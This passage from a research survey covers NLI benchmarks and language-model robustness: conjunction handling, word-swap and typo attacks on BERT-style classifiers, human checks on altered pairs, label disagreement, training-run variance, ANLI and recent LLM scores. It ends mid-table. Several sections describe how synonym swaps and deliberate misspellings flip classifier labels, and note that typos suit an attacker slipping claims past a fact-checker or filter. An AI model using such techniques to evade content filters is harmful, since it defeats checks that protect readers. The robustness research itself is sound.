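*Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) found that RoBERTa and DeBERTa have some ability to identify when a statement about two people applies to each of them separately.

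### Results from language models

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Ability of ChatGPT and GPT-4*, ran language models on 623 ConjNLI pairs, the size of the development set. With one solved example in the prompt, ChatGPT scored 47.0% and GPT-4 scored 72.7%, while people averaged 89%. Without any training on MultiNLI, GPT-4 did somewhat better than RoBERTa had after iterative fine-tuning. GPT-4 got only 64.1% on MultiNLI in the same study and sometimes didn't output a valid label, so some of its ConjNLI errors may come from the answer format or the labeling conventions rather than from conjunctions.

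Later models had trouble with long chains of conjuncts. *On the logical skills of large language models* (2025) used a test based on formal logic problems. When the problems used logical symbols, Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy fell from 97.3% with two conjuncts to 52.4% with ten, and Mistral Large's fell from 99.2% to 76.2%.

*LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA* (Junias and Pacheco, 2026) combined pairs of everyday answers with "and", "or" and "neither/nor". One question says that Sammy wanted to go where the people were, and asks where he might go. Depending on the version, the right option is "local events and social venues", "local events or empty parks", or "neither quiet retreats nor empty parks". Gemini 3 Flash Preview's F1 score, averaged over the answer options, was 82.5% with "and", 70.1% with "or" and 39.6% with "neither/nor". Llama 3.3 70B scored 13.4% with "neither/nor", below the 25% expected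 from guessing among four options.

The question itself partly explains the "neither/nor" result, which looks like a failure to understand negation. "Neither quiet retreats nor empty parks" is a strange answer to "Where might he go?", and a model that selects for places Sammy would like will pick an option that names some. A human check also found that only 73.6% of the "neither/nor" labels were right, and people answered seven of ten such questions correctly. Small models trained on the dataset scored between 85% and 90% on these questions. If the test kept the faulty labels, these scores suggest that the models learned patterns in the options the program wrote, as NLI models had learned patterns in crowdworkers' writing.

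Models trained to reason at length before answering no longer seem to confuse "and" with "or" in simple cases. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando et al., 2026) tested four open-weight reasoning models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and three ordinary models on 20 problems for each of ten kinds of inference. The reasoning models always rejected the inferences from "It is raining" to "It is raining and it is cold" and from "It must be raining or snowing" to "It must be raining". The ordinary models rejected these about 90% of the time when they reasoned step by step and about 60% when they answered immediately.

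The reasoning models did worse where English departs from textbook logic. They accepted the inference from "You may have cake or fruit" to "You may have cake" only 36% of the time, compared with 80% for the ordinary models with step-by-step reasoning. This is the same free-choice inference as in the striker and midfielder example. The reasoning models also usually agreed that an obligation to tell the truth implies an obligation "to tell the truth or lie", which follows in standard formal logic but sounds wrong to most people.

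RoBERTa had ignored the conjunction, whereas these models apply its Boolean meaning too rigidly. Ozeki and colleagues took the "everyday" answers from well-known examples in linguistics and philosophy, and did not survey ordinary speakers about each problem. Part of the disagreement also comes from how the task is worded. When told to use the natural, intuitive interpretation, gpt-oss-120b gave the everyday answer to 49% of the problems where the two standards conflict, up from 9%. OLMo 3.1 32B Think, another reasoning model, rose from 31% to 75%.

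## 2019–2022: Doubts about the attacks and the labels

From 2019, several research groups tested the attacks and stress tests themselves. They found that many altered sentences no longer mean the same as the originals, that people often disagree about the correct label, and that the same model's stress-test score can vary a lot between training runs.

### How many altered sentences keep their meaning

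TextFooler and the genetic search by Alzantot and colleagues are supposed to replace words with near-synonyms. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Reviews altered by TextFooler averaged 3.28, and those altered by the genetic search averaged 2.70. Earlier studies had often asked instead how "similar" the original and altered texts were, and people may call two texts similar just because only a few words differ.

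In one film review, TextFooler changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier switched its label from positive to negative, which was reasonable because the new wording is negative.

Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to set stricter limits. The vectors of the old and new words had to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, and the original and altered texts a similarity of at least 0.98. They also rejected any swap that a grammar checker flagged. With these limits, people on average agreed that the altered reviews kept their meaning. The table shows how often the attack changed a correct BERT prediction on the two NLI datasets.

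| Limits on the attack | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's own | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| All the stricter limits | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Stricter, but no grammar check | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Stricter, but no sentence-similarity limit | 31.2% | 44.4% |
| Stricter, but no word-similarity limit | 69.8% | 82.7% |

The same paper also shows that, under equal limits, the genetic search succeeded slightly more often than TextFooler on film reviews but needed about 40 times as many queries. TextFooler's higher published success rate had come from looser limits.

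The 7.2% and 14.8% figures probably underestimate how many pairs a meaning-preserving swap can flip. The human ratings covered only reviews, and one word is a large part of an eight-word hypothesis, so even a harmless swap may fail the 0.98 limit. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, also point out that such strict limits exclude many swaps that people accept.

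Their own results are even less favourable to the attacks. They took 100 swaps from each of four attacks on news articles and Yelp reviews, and showed people each swap with a few words of context. For 24% of TextFooler's swaps and 7% of BERT-ATTACK's, people at least "somewhat agreed" that the meaning survived.

An attack on a long text usually changes several words, and Hauser and colleagues call it valid only if every swap is acceptable. They estimated the share of valid attacks like this:

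share valid = sum over i of p(i) × v^i

Here p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words, and v is the share of single-word swaps that people accept. With v at 24%, an attack has a 24% chance of being valid if it changes one word, about 6% if it changes two, and just over 1% if it changes three. Averaged over the actual attacks, about 4% of TextFooler's successes were valid, and the share ranged from 1% to 4% across all four attack methods.

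Those figures don't carry over directly to NLI. TextFooler typically changes only one or two words of a hypothesis, so at the same acceptance rate, between 6% and 24% of its successes would be valid. Keeping the meaning is also a stricter condition than keeping the label. If the premise says a man is holding a guitar, the hypothesis "The man is holding a saxophone" contradicts it, and still does when "saxophone" becomes "trumpet".

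### Human checks on altered NLI pairs

The best evidence about labels comes from Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*. They built a robustness benchmark, AdvGLUE, by running many published attacks on standard tasks, including MultiNLI, and then filtering the results. Their abstract says that around 90% of the generated examples change the meaning or mislead human annotators. The detailed figures are less damning, because people never saw most of the rejected examples. Out of every 100 successful word-level attacks on MultiNLI:

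- 41 dropped out because they didn't also fool the other models used for the test.
- 39 dropped out because they changed more than 15% of the words.
- 9 dropped out because fewer than four of five crowdworkers agreed on a label.
- 5 dropped out because the workers agreed on a different label from the original.
- 6 remained.

So workers saw 19 of the 100 and rejected 14, or about 70%. That share probably overstates the damage done by the attacks. In a check on ordinary MultiNLI pairs, the same workers chose the gold label 80% of the time. If their errors were independent, about a quarter of unaltered pairs would also fail the four-out-of-five rule. The first filter may also select bad examples, since an edit that changes the correct answer should change every model's prediction.

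Workers rejected almost four in five of the TextFooler examples they saw, but only about a third of those from TextBugger. TextBugger makes typing errors by swapping letters, splitting a word with a space or writing "0" for "o". In one pair the workers accepted, "matching programs" in the premise became "mathcing programs", and the models' answer changed from entailment to contradiction.

### Does an attacker need good English?

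Defenders of the attacks can reply that a real attacker cares about the outcome, not style. Morris and colleagues give the example of someone who alters an illegal PDF to get it past a filter. Its readers know about the changes and don't mind them, as long as they can still understand the document.

This is a good reply to complaints about grammar. One AdvGLUE premise says that in Nigeria "over 2.7 million people exist infected with HIV", with "exist" replacing the original "are". Readers can still understand the clumsy sentence, but the models wrongly concluded that it entails a claim about 2.7 *percent* of infected people. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) objects that a grammar checker can easily detect such attacks. But the checker that Morris and colleagues used found new errors in only 27% of TextFooler's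 SNLI examples and 20% of its MultiNLI examples. A filter that blocked bad grammar would also block many honest users.

The reply doesn't apply to changes of meaning, however, and those account for most of the lost success. Dropping the grammar check raised the strict attack's success on SNLI only from 7.2% to 9.0%, while dropping the word-similarity limit raised it to 69.8%. An attacker who wants to get a false claim past a fact-checker also needs readers to understand that claim, so a swap that turns it into a different claim gains the attacker nothing. Typing errors suit this attacker much better than doubtful synonyms.

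The finished AdvGLUE test has 1,864 pairs based on MultiNLI. Slightly under half come from word-level attacks, and the rest include paraphrases, Naik and colleagues' tautologies and number problems, and pairs that people wrote to fool a model. Another 304 pairs come from RTE, a two-label dataset drawn from the early entailment competitions. The table gives accuracy on the ordinary pairs and on AdvGLUE. The MultiNLI figures are for genres that also occur in the training data.

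| Model (large versions) | MultiNLI | AdvGLUE, MultiNLI part | RTE | AdvGLUE, RTE part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.8% | 28.7% | 69.0% | 40.5% |
| ELECTRA | 90.7% | 14.6% | 90.3% | 23.0% |
| RoBERTa | 89.7% | 50.8% | 86.6% | 45.4% |
| T5 | 89.0% | 48.4% | 84.1% | 62.8% |
| ALBERT | 89.3% | 51.8% | 88.5% | 73.0% |
| DeBERTa | 91.0% | 58.4% | 90.3% | 78.9% |

These scores show that real errors remain after people have checked the labels, and that the errors extend to models that weren't used to choose the examples, such as ELECTRA, which scored lowest. The scores don't measure how often an attack works, because Wang and colleagues kept word-level and paraphrase examples only if they had already fooled versions of BERT and RoBERTa.

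### When people disagree about the label

All these checks assume that each pair has one correct label. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether disagreement about labels is just carelessness. They took pairs from five datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI, and had 50 people rate each pair on a scale instead of choosing one of three labels. If carelessness were the cause, the answers should converge as more ratings come in, but very often they didn't. Giving the raters more context didn't remove the disagreement either.

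Some disagreement does come from mistakes. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes an NLI task in which usually only one label was right, but workers disagreed because they had trouble imagining a different scenario.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, built ChaosNLI by collecting 100 new labels for each of 1,514 SNLI pairs and 1,599 MultiNLI pairs. They chose pairs on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. To keep out careless workers, they gave an entrance test, mixed in easy pairs with known answers, and blocked anyone who got fewer than 75% of the easy pairs right.

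In a quarter of the SNLI pairs and almost a third of the MultiNLI pairs, the new majority label differed from the old one. For example, one pair has a premise about a woman on a bench wearing headphones and the hypothesis "A woman is listening to music". The gold label was entailment, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral. Five labels were too few to find the usual answer, even though the pair isn't especially ambiguous.

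Other pairs do divide people. In one, the premise describes someone gliding under a huge parachute at sunrise, and the hypothesis is "The person is falling to safety with the parachute". Fifty people chose entailment and fifty chose neutral. Someone gliding under a parachute is normally on the way to a safe landing, but the premise doesn't say so.

### Measuring the gap between a model and a crowd

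Accuracy doesn't measure whether a model's probabilities reflect how unclear the parachute pair is. In an invented example, one model gives the pair 90% entailment and 10% neutral, and another gives it 60% and 40%. Both predict entailment, so accuracy scores them the same, but only the second is close to the crowd's split of labels.

Nie and colleagues compared the two sets of probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon distance. It starts from the average m of the crowd's distribution p and the model's distribution q:

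m = (p + q) / 2

KL(p, m) = sum over labels of p(label) × log [ p(label) / m(label) ]

distance = square root of [ ( KL(p, m) + KL(q, m) ) / 2 ]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. For the confident model, m is 70% entailment and 30% neutral. With natural logarithms, which the published figures appear to use:

- KL(p, m) = 0.5 × log(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.087
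- KL(q, m) = 0.9 × log(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.116
- The average is about 0.102, and its square root is 0.32.

The less confident model has a distance of only 0.07. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and about 0.83 if they have no label in common.

On the SNLI pairs, a second crowd of 100 people differed from the first by an average distance of 0.06. The best model's distance was 0.22, and a program that gave all three labels equal probability scored 0.38. On the MultiNLI pairs, the second crowd's distance was 0.07, but every model scored between 0.31 and 0.32, slightly worse than the 0.30 for equal probabilities. Larger models predicted the majority label more often than smaller ones, but on MultiNLI they were slightly further from the crowd.

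This isn't very surprising, since the models had been trained on single labels, which don't show how a crowd would split. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had likewise found that models' uncertainty didn't match people's. Researchers still use ChaosNLI for this purpose. *SHALA-LLM* (2026), for example, uses it to align language models with ambiguous labels.

Models were also more accurate on ChaosNLI pairs where people agreed more about the label. They got about 90% right on the pairs with the most agreement and about 50% on those with the least. Nie and colleagues question whether raising scores on the low-agreement pairs is worthwhile, because a model can improve there only by guessing which label got a few more votes.

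### The same model, trained again

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small final classifier. They then tested all 100 models on HANS, whose hypotheses reuse the premise's words. In the table, the rows after the first cover only pairs that the heuristics get wrong.

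| Test | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| HANS, lexical overlap | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| – subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| – phrases like "behind the manager" | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| – passives | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| HANS, subsequence | 1% | 14% | 5% |
| HANS, constituent | 3% | 24% | 13% |

These differences don't show up in the MultiNLI scores. On average, two of the models agreed on 93% of MultiNLI's pairs, even though some had partly learned to tell subjects from objects and others hadn't at all.

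McCoy and colleagues think the cause lies in training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Many different settings of the weights fit MultiNLI about equally well. Some use grammar and others use word overlap, and the training data barely favours either kind because so few of MultiNLI's pairs contradict the overlap heuristic. The starting weights and the order of examples then determine which kind a run ends up with.

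Later work supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that the models that did better on the overlap pairs and those that did worse lie in separate basins of the loss surface, meaning that training had led the two groups to different solutions.

### Why test items rise and fall together

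In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) trained several models ten times each and tested them on a wider range of stress tests. The gap between the best and worst runs was about 4 points on HANS as a whole and 10 points on Naik and colleagues' number test, while scores on SNLI and MultiNLI hardly varied.

They traced the difference to how the test items relate to one another. For a test with N items, the variance of the accuracy has two parts:

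variance of accuracy = (1/N²) × [ sum of the items' own variances + 2 × sum of the covariances between pairs of items ]

The covariance between two items is positive if a model tends to get both right or both wrong in the same run. Suppose a test has 1,000 items and a model has a 50% chance of getting each one right. If the items are independent, the lucky and unlucky results nearly cancel out, and the standard deviation of the score is 1.6 percentage points. If the items come in ten groups of 100 near-copies, and the model gets each group entirely right or entirely wrong, the test in effect has only ten items, and the standard deviation is almost 16 percentage points.

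Zhou and colleagues calculated both parts for BERT. The last column gives the standard deviation that would remain if the items didn't move together.

| Test | Standard deviation (points) | Items' own variance only |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Glockner and colleagues' single-word test | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Negation | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Antonyms | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| Word overlap | 0.90 | 0.19 |
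| HANS | 1.51 | 0.10 |
| Numbers | 3.76 | 0.33 |

HANS and the number test both come from templates or fixed rules, so many of their items are near-copies. On HANS, the predictions that varied together mostly formed blocks that matched the templates. But near-copying doesn't fully explain the pattern, because the two most strongly linked items came from different templates and had different labels. One tested whether "Though the author encouraged the lawyer, the tourist waited" entails "The author encouraged the lawyer", and the other whether "The lawyer thought that the senators supported the manager" entails "The senators supported the manager".

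The two explanations are complementary. Chance affects which rule a model learns in training, and when hundreds of test items depend on the same rule, the score changes a lot between training runs. Scores should vary less on tests made from real sentences, such as ConjNLI. Zhou and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.66 points on a set of naturally occurring number problems and 3.47 on an artificial set.

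When Zhou and colleagues used part of each stress test to select a checkpoint, average scores often rose, but the spread between runs didn't reliably shrink. They recommend reporting several runs along with both parts of the variance, and building more varied tests.

### Which earlier results hold up

Doubts about whether attacks preserve meaning apply most to TextFooler's near-zero scores. BERT's 4% accuracy on SNLI under this attack greatly overstates how easily real synonyms fool the model, though some attacks still succeed under strict limits. RL-ATTACK (2026) deserves even more suspicion because it has no synonym list. The single-word test by Glockner and colleagues is more reliable because three people checked every pair. The tautology tests, whose labels follow from logic, are also more reliable, as is the finding that the word "nobody" leads models to label neutral pairs as contradictions.

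Disagreement among annotators can't explain the attacks' success. All five annotators agreed on 58% of the SNLI pairs that Bowman and colleagues checked. If the pairs that TextFooler attacked were similar, it must have succeeded on at least nine in ten of the unanimous ones to reach its overall success rate of about 95%. Whether those altered sentences kept their labels is a separate question, which depends on whether the changes preserved their meaning. Disagreement matters more for small differences between good models on SNLI and MultiNLI, because many of the remaining errors are on pairs that people label differently. It matters little for HANS, on which three linguists scored 97%, and it doesn't affect the finding that the label can often be predicted from the hypothesis alone.

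Variation between training runs casts more doubt on comparisons than on the failures themselves. BERT's original score of 16% on HANS's overlap pairs could have been anything from 5% to 55%. The low scores on the subsequence and constituent pairs hold up, because none of the 100 models scored above 24% on either, and guessing would score 50%. RoBERTa's 8-point lead over BERT on the number test is within the range that retraining can produce. The same doubt applies to some repairs, such as *UNMASK* (2026), which raised BERT's score on the overlap pairs from 9.5% to 54.3%. Ordinary BERT models cover almost that whole range by chance, so such a gain is convincing only as an average over many runs. Min and colleagues' gain from swapped sentences is more convincing, because it raised accuracy on these pairs to 73%, well above the best of the 100 ordinary models.

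## 2019–2026: Examples written to fool the model, and the move to large language models

Most earlier attacks and stress tests used programs to write or alter sentences. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) instead had crowdworkers write hypotheses to make a then-current model fail, and had other people check the labels. The resulting dataset, usually called ANLI, later became one of the few NLI tests that researchers still ran on large language models.

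### Three rounds against stronger models

Each writer received a short passage as the premise and a label to aim for. A round went like this:

1. The writer composes a hypothesis that fits the label but might fool the model.
2. The model labels the pair, and the writer sees its probabilities. If the model is right, the writer tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in the later ones.
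3. If the model is wrong, two other people check the label, and a third breaks any tie. Nie and colleagues discard pairs that remain in dispute.
4. Nie and colleagues train a stronger model on the new pairs and start the next round against it.

According to one passage, melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons, which act at a distance. The writer's hypothesis was "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The passage contradicts this hypothesis, but the model predicted entailment.

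| Round | Model to fool | Source of premises | Training pairs | Test pairs | Attempts that fooled the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | Wikipedia | 16,946 | 1,000 | 18.3% |
| 2 | RoBERTa | Wikipedia | 45,460 | 1,000 | 8.1% |
| 3 | RoBERTa, also trained on round 2 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, how-to guides | 100,459 | 1,200 | 8.6% |

The last column counts only errors that the checkers confirmed. Writers needed more tries as the models improved, averaging 3.4 in the first round and 6.4 in each later round. The training sets also include hypotheses that the model classified correctly, but the test sets contain only confirmed errors.

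### Accuracy at release

The table gives accuracy on each round's test set and on MultiNLI. "All" means SNLI, MultiNLI, the fact-checking dataset FEVER, and the training pairs from all three rounds.

| Model | Trained on | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI and MultiNLI | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% | 86.7% |
| RoBERTa | SNLI and MultiNLI | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% | 90.8% |
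| BERT | All | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% | 86.0% |
| XLNet | All | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% | 89.6% |
| RoBERTa | All | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 91.0% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | All | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% | 60.2% |

BERT scored zero on round 1 because that test contains only pairs it got wrong. In rounds 2 and 3, the writers tried to fool several copies of RoBERTa, with one picked at random for each attempt. A copy could get right some of the pairs that had fooled another, and the copies scored about 20% on their own rounds.

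The last row is more worrying, because on rounds 2 and 3 RoBERTa did only two or three points better with the premise than without it. Nie and colleagues conclude that these rounds were too hard for the best models of the time. But the hypothesis-only model scored 43% to 50%, where guessing gives 33%, so ANLI also has giveaway patterns of its own. These differ from those in SNLI and MultiNLI, because a hypothesis-only model trained on those two datasets scored no better than chance on ANLI.

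Training on ANLI helped with some of the 2018 stress tests. When Nie and colleagues added ANLI to RoBERTa's training data, accuracy rose from 62% to 81% on numerical reasoning and from 82% to 86% on antonyms. Scores on negation and word overlap changed by less than a percentage point, though they say that ANLI helped there too.

### A test tied to the models of 2019

One objection to collecting data this way is that the examples reflect what one or two models found hard. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) predicts that writers will try many ideas at first and then converge on whatever the model handles worst. The mix of examples changed between rounds. Nie and colleagues found that numbers and dates mattered in 38% of a sample from round 1 and 32% from round 2. In round 3, after the model had been trained on examples from the first two rounds, the share fell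 to 10%, or 17% by another figure in their paper.

The accuracy table supports the objection too. After the same training, RoBERTa beat XLNet by six points on round 1, where the writers had tried to fool BERT, but lost to it by two to four points on rounds 2 and 3, where they had tried to fool RoBERTa. RoBERTa's lead over BERT shrank from 16 points to less than one. Someone who looked only at the later rounds would think that BERT and RoBERTa were about equally good, although RoBERTa was five points ahead on MultiNLI.

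The examples aren't specific to a single model, though. BERT scored below chance on the rounds that targeted RoBERTa, so the two models share many weaknesses. The objection also matters less for newer models. Nobody chose these pairs to fool a language model of 2026, so if one does badly on them, the selection explains the low score only to the extent that the model shares RoBERTa's weaknesses.

### "Lost in Inference"

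By 2024, developers had mostly stopped reporting NLI scores for new language models. Madaan and colleagues tested whether the old datasets could still be used to tell such models apart. They used SNLI, MultiNLI, HANS, round 3 of ANLI, and αNLI, in which a model picks the more plausible of two explanations for a pair of observations. They evaluated three sizes of Llama 3.1 (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters) and three Mistral models of increasing size.

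Larger models did better on every dataset except αNLI, where Llama's accuracy levelled off at about 85% with 70 billion parameters. With solved examples in the prompt, the best models reached 80% to 90% on some of the other datasets, but none got above 70% on ANLI. The best models still did far better on ANLI than a BERT model trained for the task.

To see how accuracy develops during training, Madaan and colleagues also trained two new models on 2 trillion tokens. The 70-billion-parameter model began to improve on ANLI after about 250 billion tokens and passed BERT after 500 billion. The 8-billion-parameter model never got above chance on SNLI, MultiNLI or HANS, and its scores fluctuated too much to be a good guide to whether training was going well. On SNLI, the rank correlation between accuracy and the amount of training was 0.05 for the smaller model and 0.64 for the larger one, where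 1 would mean a steady rise.

High scores on MultiNLI are harder to interpret, because some of the remaining answers marked wrong aren't clearly wrong. In one pair, the premise is "I thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's", and the hypothesis is that the speaker expected to like Liddy's campaign the best. The gold label is neutral, but the largest Llama model and 66 of 100 people answered entailment.

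Madaan and colleagues examined 40 of this model's MultiNLI predictions, focusing on its errors, and found some ambiguity in every pair. This is less surprising if the 40 pairs came from ChaosNLI, as their published examples do, because that dataset consists of pairs on which the original annotators disagreed. The models' label probabilities were closer to the spread of human answers than older models' were, and larger models came closer than smaller ones, but the answers of two groups of people were still much more alike.

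### Scores from 2026

The widest set of recent scores comes from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* They gave eight language models a short prompt without solved examples and asked for a one-word answer. Seven of the models had to answer without reasoning first. Grok 4.7, which can't turn reasoning off, answered only 400 pairs per task. The ANLI figures are averages over the three rounds. The last two columns come from an experiment described below.

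| Model | MultiNLI | ANLI | Kept without nouns: MultiNLI | Kept without nouns: ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained for the task | 87.8% | 56.1% | 72% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 75.2% | 63% | 29% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 61.6% | 70% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 51.4% | 68% | 14% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 55.6% | 47% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 71.4% | 56% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 57.7% | 49% | 25% |
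| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 63.6% | 36% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 71.8% | 77.9% | 43% | 38% |

On MultiNLI, most of these models did no better than RoBERTa, a much smaller model from 2019. That doesn't mean they understand less, because RoBERTa had learned from hundreds of thousands of MultiNLI pairs how the dataset's annotators used the three labels, while the language models were given only the labels' names. Muse Glimmer gave the same answer to 63% of the pairs, which probably explains its low score.

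Grok 4.7 had the highest score on ANLI and one of the lowest on MultiNLI. The small sample may account for some of this. Another possible reason is that careful reasoning leads a model to call a pair neutral when the hypothesis is only very likely, whereas MultiNLI's annotators often labeled such pairs as entailment. Grok's ANLI score suggests that the other models would do better if they could reason before answering.

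In *The ROI of Small Examples*, Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026) tested six open-weight models on round 3 of ANLI. They report macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the three labels. Without examples, Qwen 3 30B, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 27B scored between 60 and 61.5, and the smaller versions of these models scored between 45.5 and 47. The best choice of examples raised each score by two to seven points, and Gemma 3 27B scored highest, at 66.8.

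There appear to be no published ANLI or MultiNLI scores for the leading Claude, Gemini and GPT models of late 2026, so these tests can't show how much room for improvement is left. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested no Claude or Gemini model and no GPT model newer than GPT-4o. *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026), a study of robustness to informal writing, used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, note that NLI scores for current language models are scarce, and they tested five small open models.

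### Inference without nouns

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also deleted every noun from both sentences, which leaves many pairs that people find difficult or impossible to label. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

share kept = (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (ordinary accuracy − chance)

RoBERTa's accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 87.8% to 72.8%. Chance accuracy is 33.3%, so the model's margin above chance fell from 54.5 points to 39.5, about 72% of the original margin.

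Damaged sentences also push language models towards a single answer. When the nouns were removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of the MultiNLI pairs. For models that return a score for each label, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this by subtracting each label's average score over all the pairs from its score for the pair, then choosing the label with the highest result. The correction raised DeepSeek's share from 22% to 49%.

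Every model that answered immediately kept a share on MultiNLI at least one and a half times as large as on ANLI, and usually more than twice as large. The models may have memorised MultiNLI, which has been online for years, or they may have used clues that remain when nouns are removed, such as "not" and "never" in the hypothesis.

To separate the two, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made new pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, which none of the models could have seen. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5 wrote the hypotheses. They followed MultiNLI's instructions and examples for 168 of the final pairs. For another 148, their instructions ruled out the best-known clues, such as negation in contradictions.

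Without nouns, all eight models kept more on the MultiNLI-style pairs (50% to 75%) than on those without the clues (37% to 57%). The order reversed for the seven models tested with only nouns and verbs, a change that removes words like "not". They kept 42% to 59% on the MultiNLI-style pairs and 62% to 74% on the others. Memorisation can't explain the results of either test.

This is good evidence that the clues help models cope with damaged sentences. It doesn't show that models need the clues when the sentences are intact, since they correctly labeled 93% to 98% of the undamaged pairs that lacked the clues. However, these pairs are easy. One volunteer usually checked each pair, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept it only if the volunteer chose the intended label and saw no problem with the pair.

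The clues also may not explain the whole difference between MultiNLI and ANLI. Deleting numbers instead of nouns removed almost none of the four open-weight models' advantage over guessing on MultiNLI, but about 30% of it on ANLI. Many of ANLI's writers used dates and ages to fool the model, so some ANLI pairs depend on details that rarely matter in MultiNLI.

### Giveaway words in data written by language models

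Researchers increasingly use language models to write training and test data because they are faster and cheaper than crowdworkers. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, examined whether this removes annotation artifacts. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B the same instructions as SNLI's crowdworkers and had each model write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training captions.

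The artifacts got worse. A BERT classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 72% on SNLI and between 86% and 96% on the model-written versions. A simpler classifier that used only ten words scored over 60% on each model-written set but barely beat guessing on SNLI. The table lists some of the words that pointed to one label at least 80% of the time.

| Written by | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
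|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | least, activity | tall, favorite | sleeping, nobody |
| GPT-4 | outdoors, individual | friends, enjoying | swimming, pool |
| Llama 2 70B | gathered, outdoors | someone, trying | celebrity, autographs |
| Mistral 7B | there, outdoors | may, could | bench, not |

GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times. "Swimming" appears in roughly a third of the contradictions it wrote, whereas even the strongest giveaway words in SNLI each appear in only a few percent. SNLI had thousands of writers with different habits, but here one model wrote everything. Some giveaway words came from the instructions. Llama's giveaway words for neutral include "catch", which occurs in the instructions' sample sentence about puppies running to catch a stick.

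The models had probably not copied SNLI, because their hypotheses shared few words with the human-written ones for the same captions. The labels were mostly sound. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels in a sample of 300 pairs, slightly more than for SNLI, but only 84% of Mistral's.

A classifier trained on SNLI's hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses, higher than on SNLI's own, so the two sets share some artifacts. But each set was easiest for a classifier trained on that same set, so a check based on one dataset's clues can miss those in another. The new test pairs of Talman and Chatzikyriakidis have this weakness. Their hypothesis-only classifier scored just 42% on the pairs without the known clues, but it was trained on MultiNLI, so GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick may have left other clues that it couldn't detect.

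### Claims about what models still lack

*Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference*, which David Torres-Moreno and Jorge Hermosillo-Valadez posted in September 2026, argues that language models have gaps in their knowledge of how words relate and in their ability to use that knowledge. It tests two versions each of Gemma 2 and Phi-3, along with Llama 3.1 and 3.2, all small models from 2024.

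The method looks up the words of both sentences in ConceptNet, a public database of relations between concepts. It sorts the relations into four groups, according to whether the hypothesis word is equivalent to or more general than the premise word, different from it, more specific than it, or unrelated to it. The groups resemble the WordNet rules that Glockner and colleagues used in 2018. The method then prompts the model four times, each time with one group of relations. A decision tree, which learns if-then rules from labelled pairs, combines the four answers into one.

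Accuracy rose by up to 11.6 points. Llama 3.1 went from 63.1% to 74.7% on SNLI, but the medium-sized Phi-3, which started at 87.4%, hardly changed. On RTE, only the two Llama models improved significantly. The paper takes the gains as evidence that the added relations fill gaps in the models' knowledge. Its results on 1,104 diagnostic pairs, which have two labels, are less favourable to that reading:

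| What the model receives | Llama 3.2 | Phi-3 medium |
|---|---|---|
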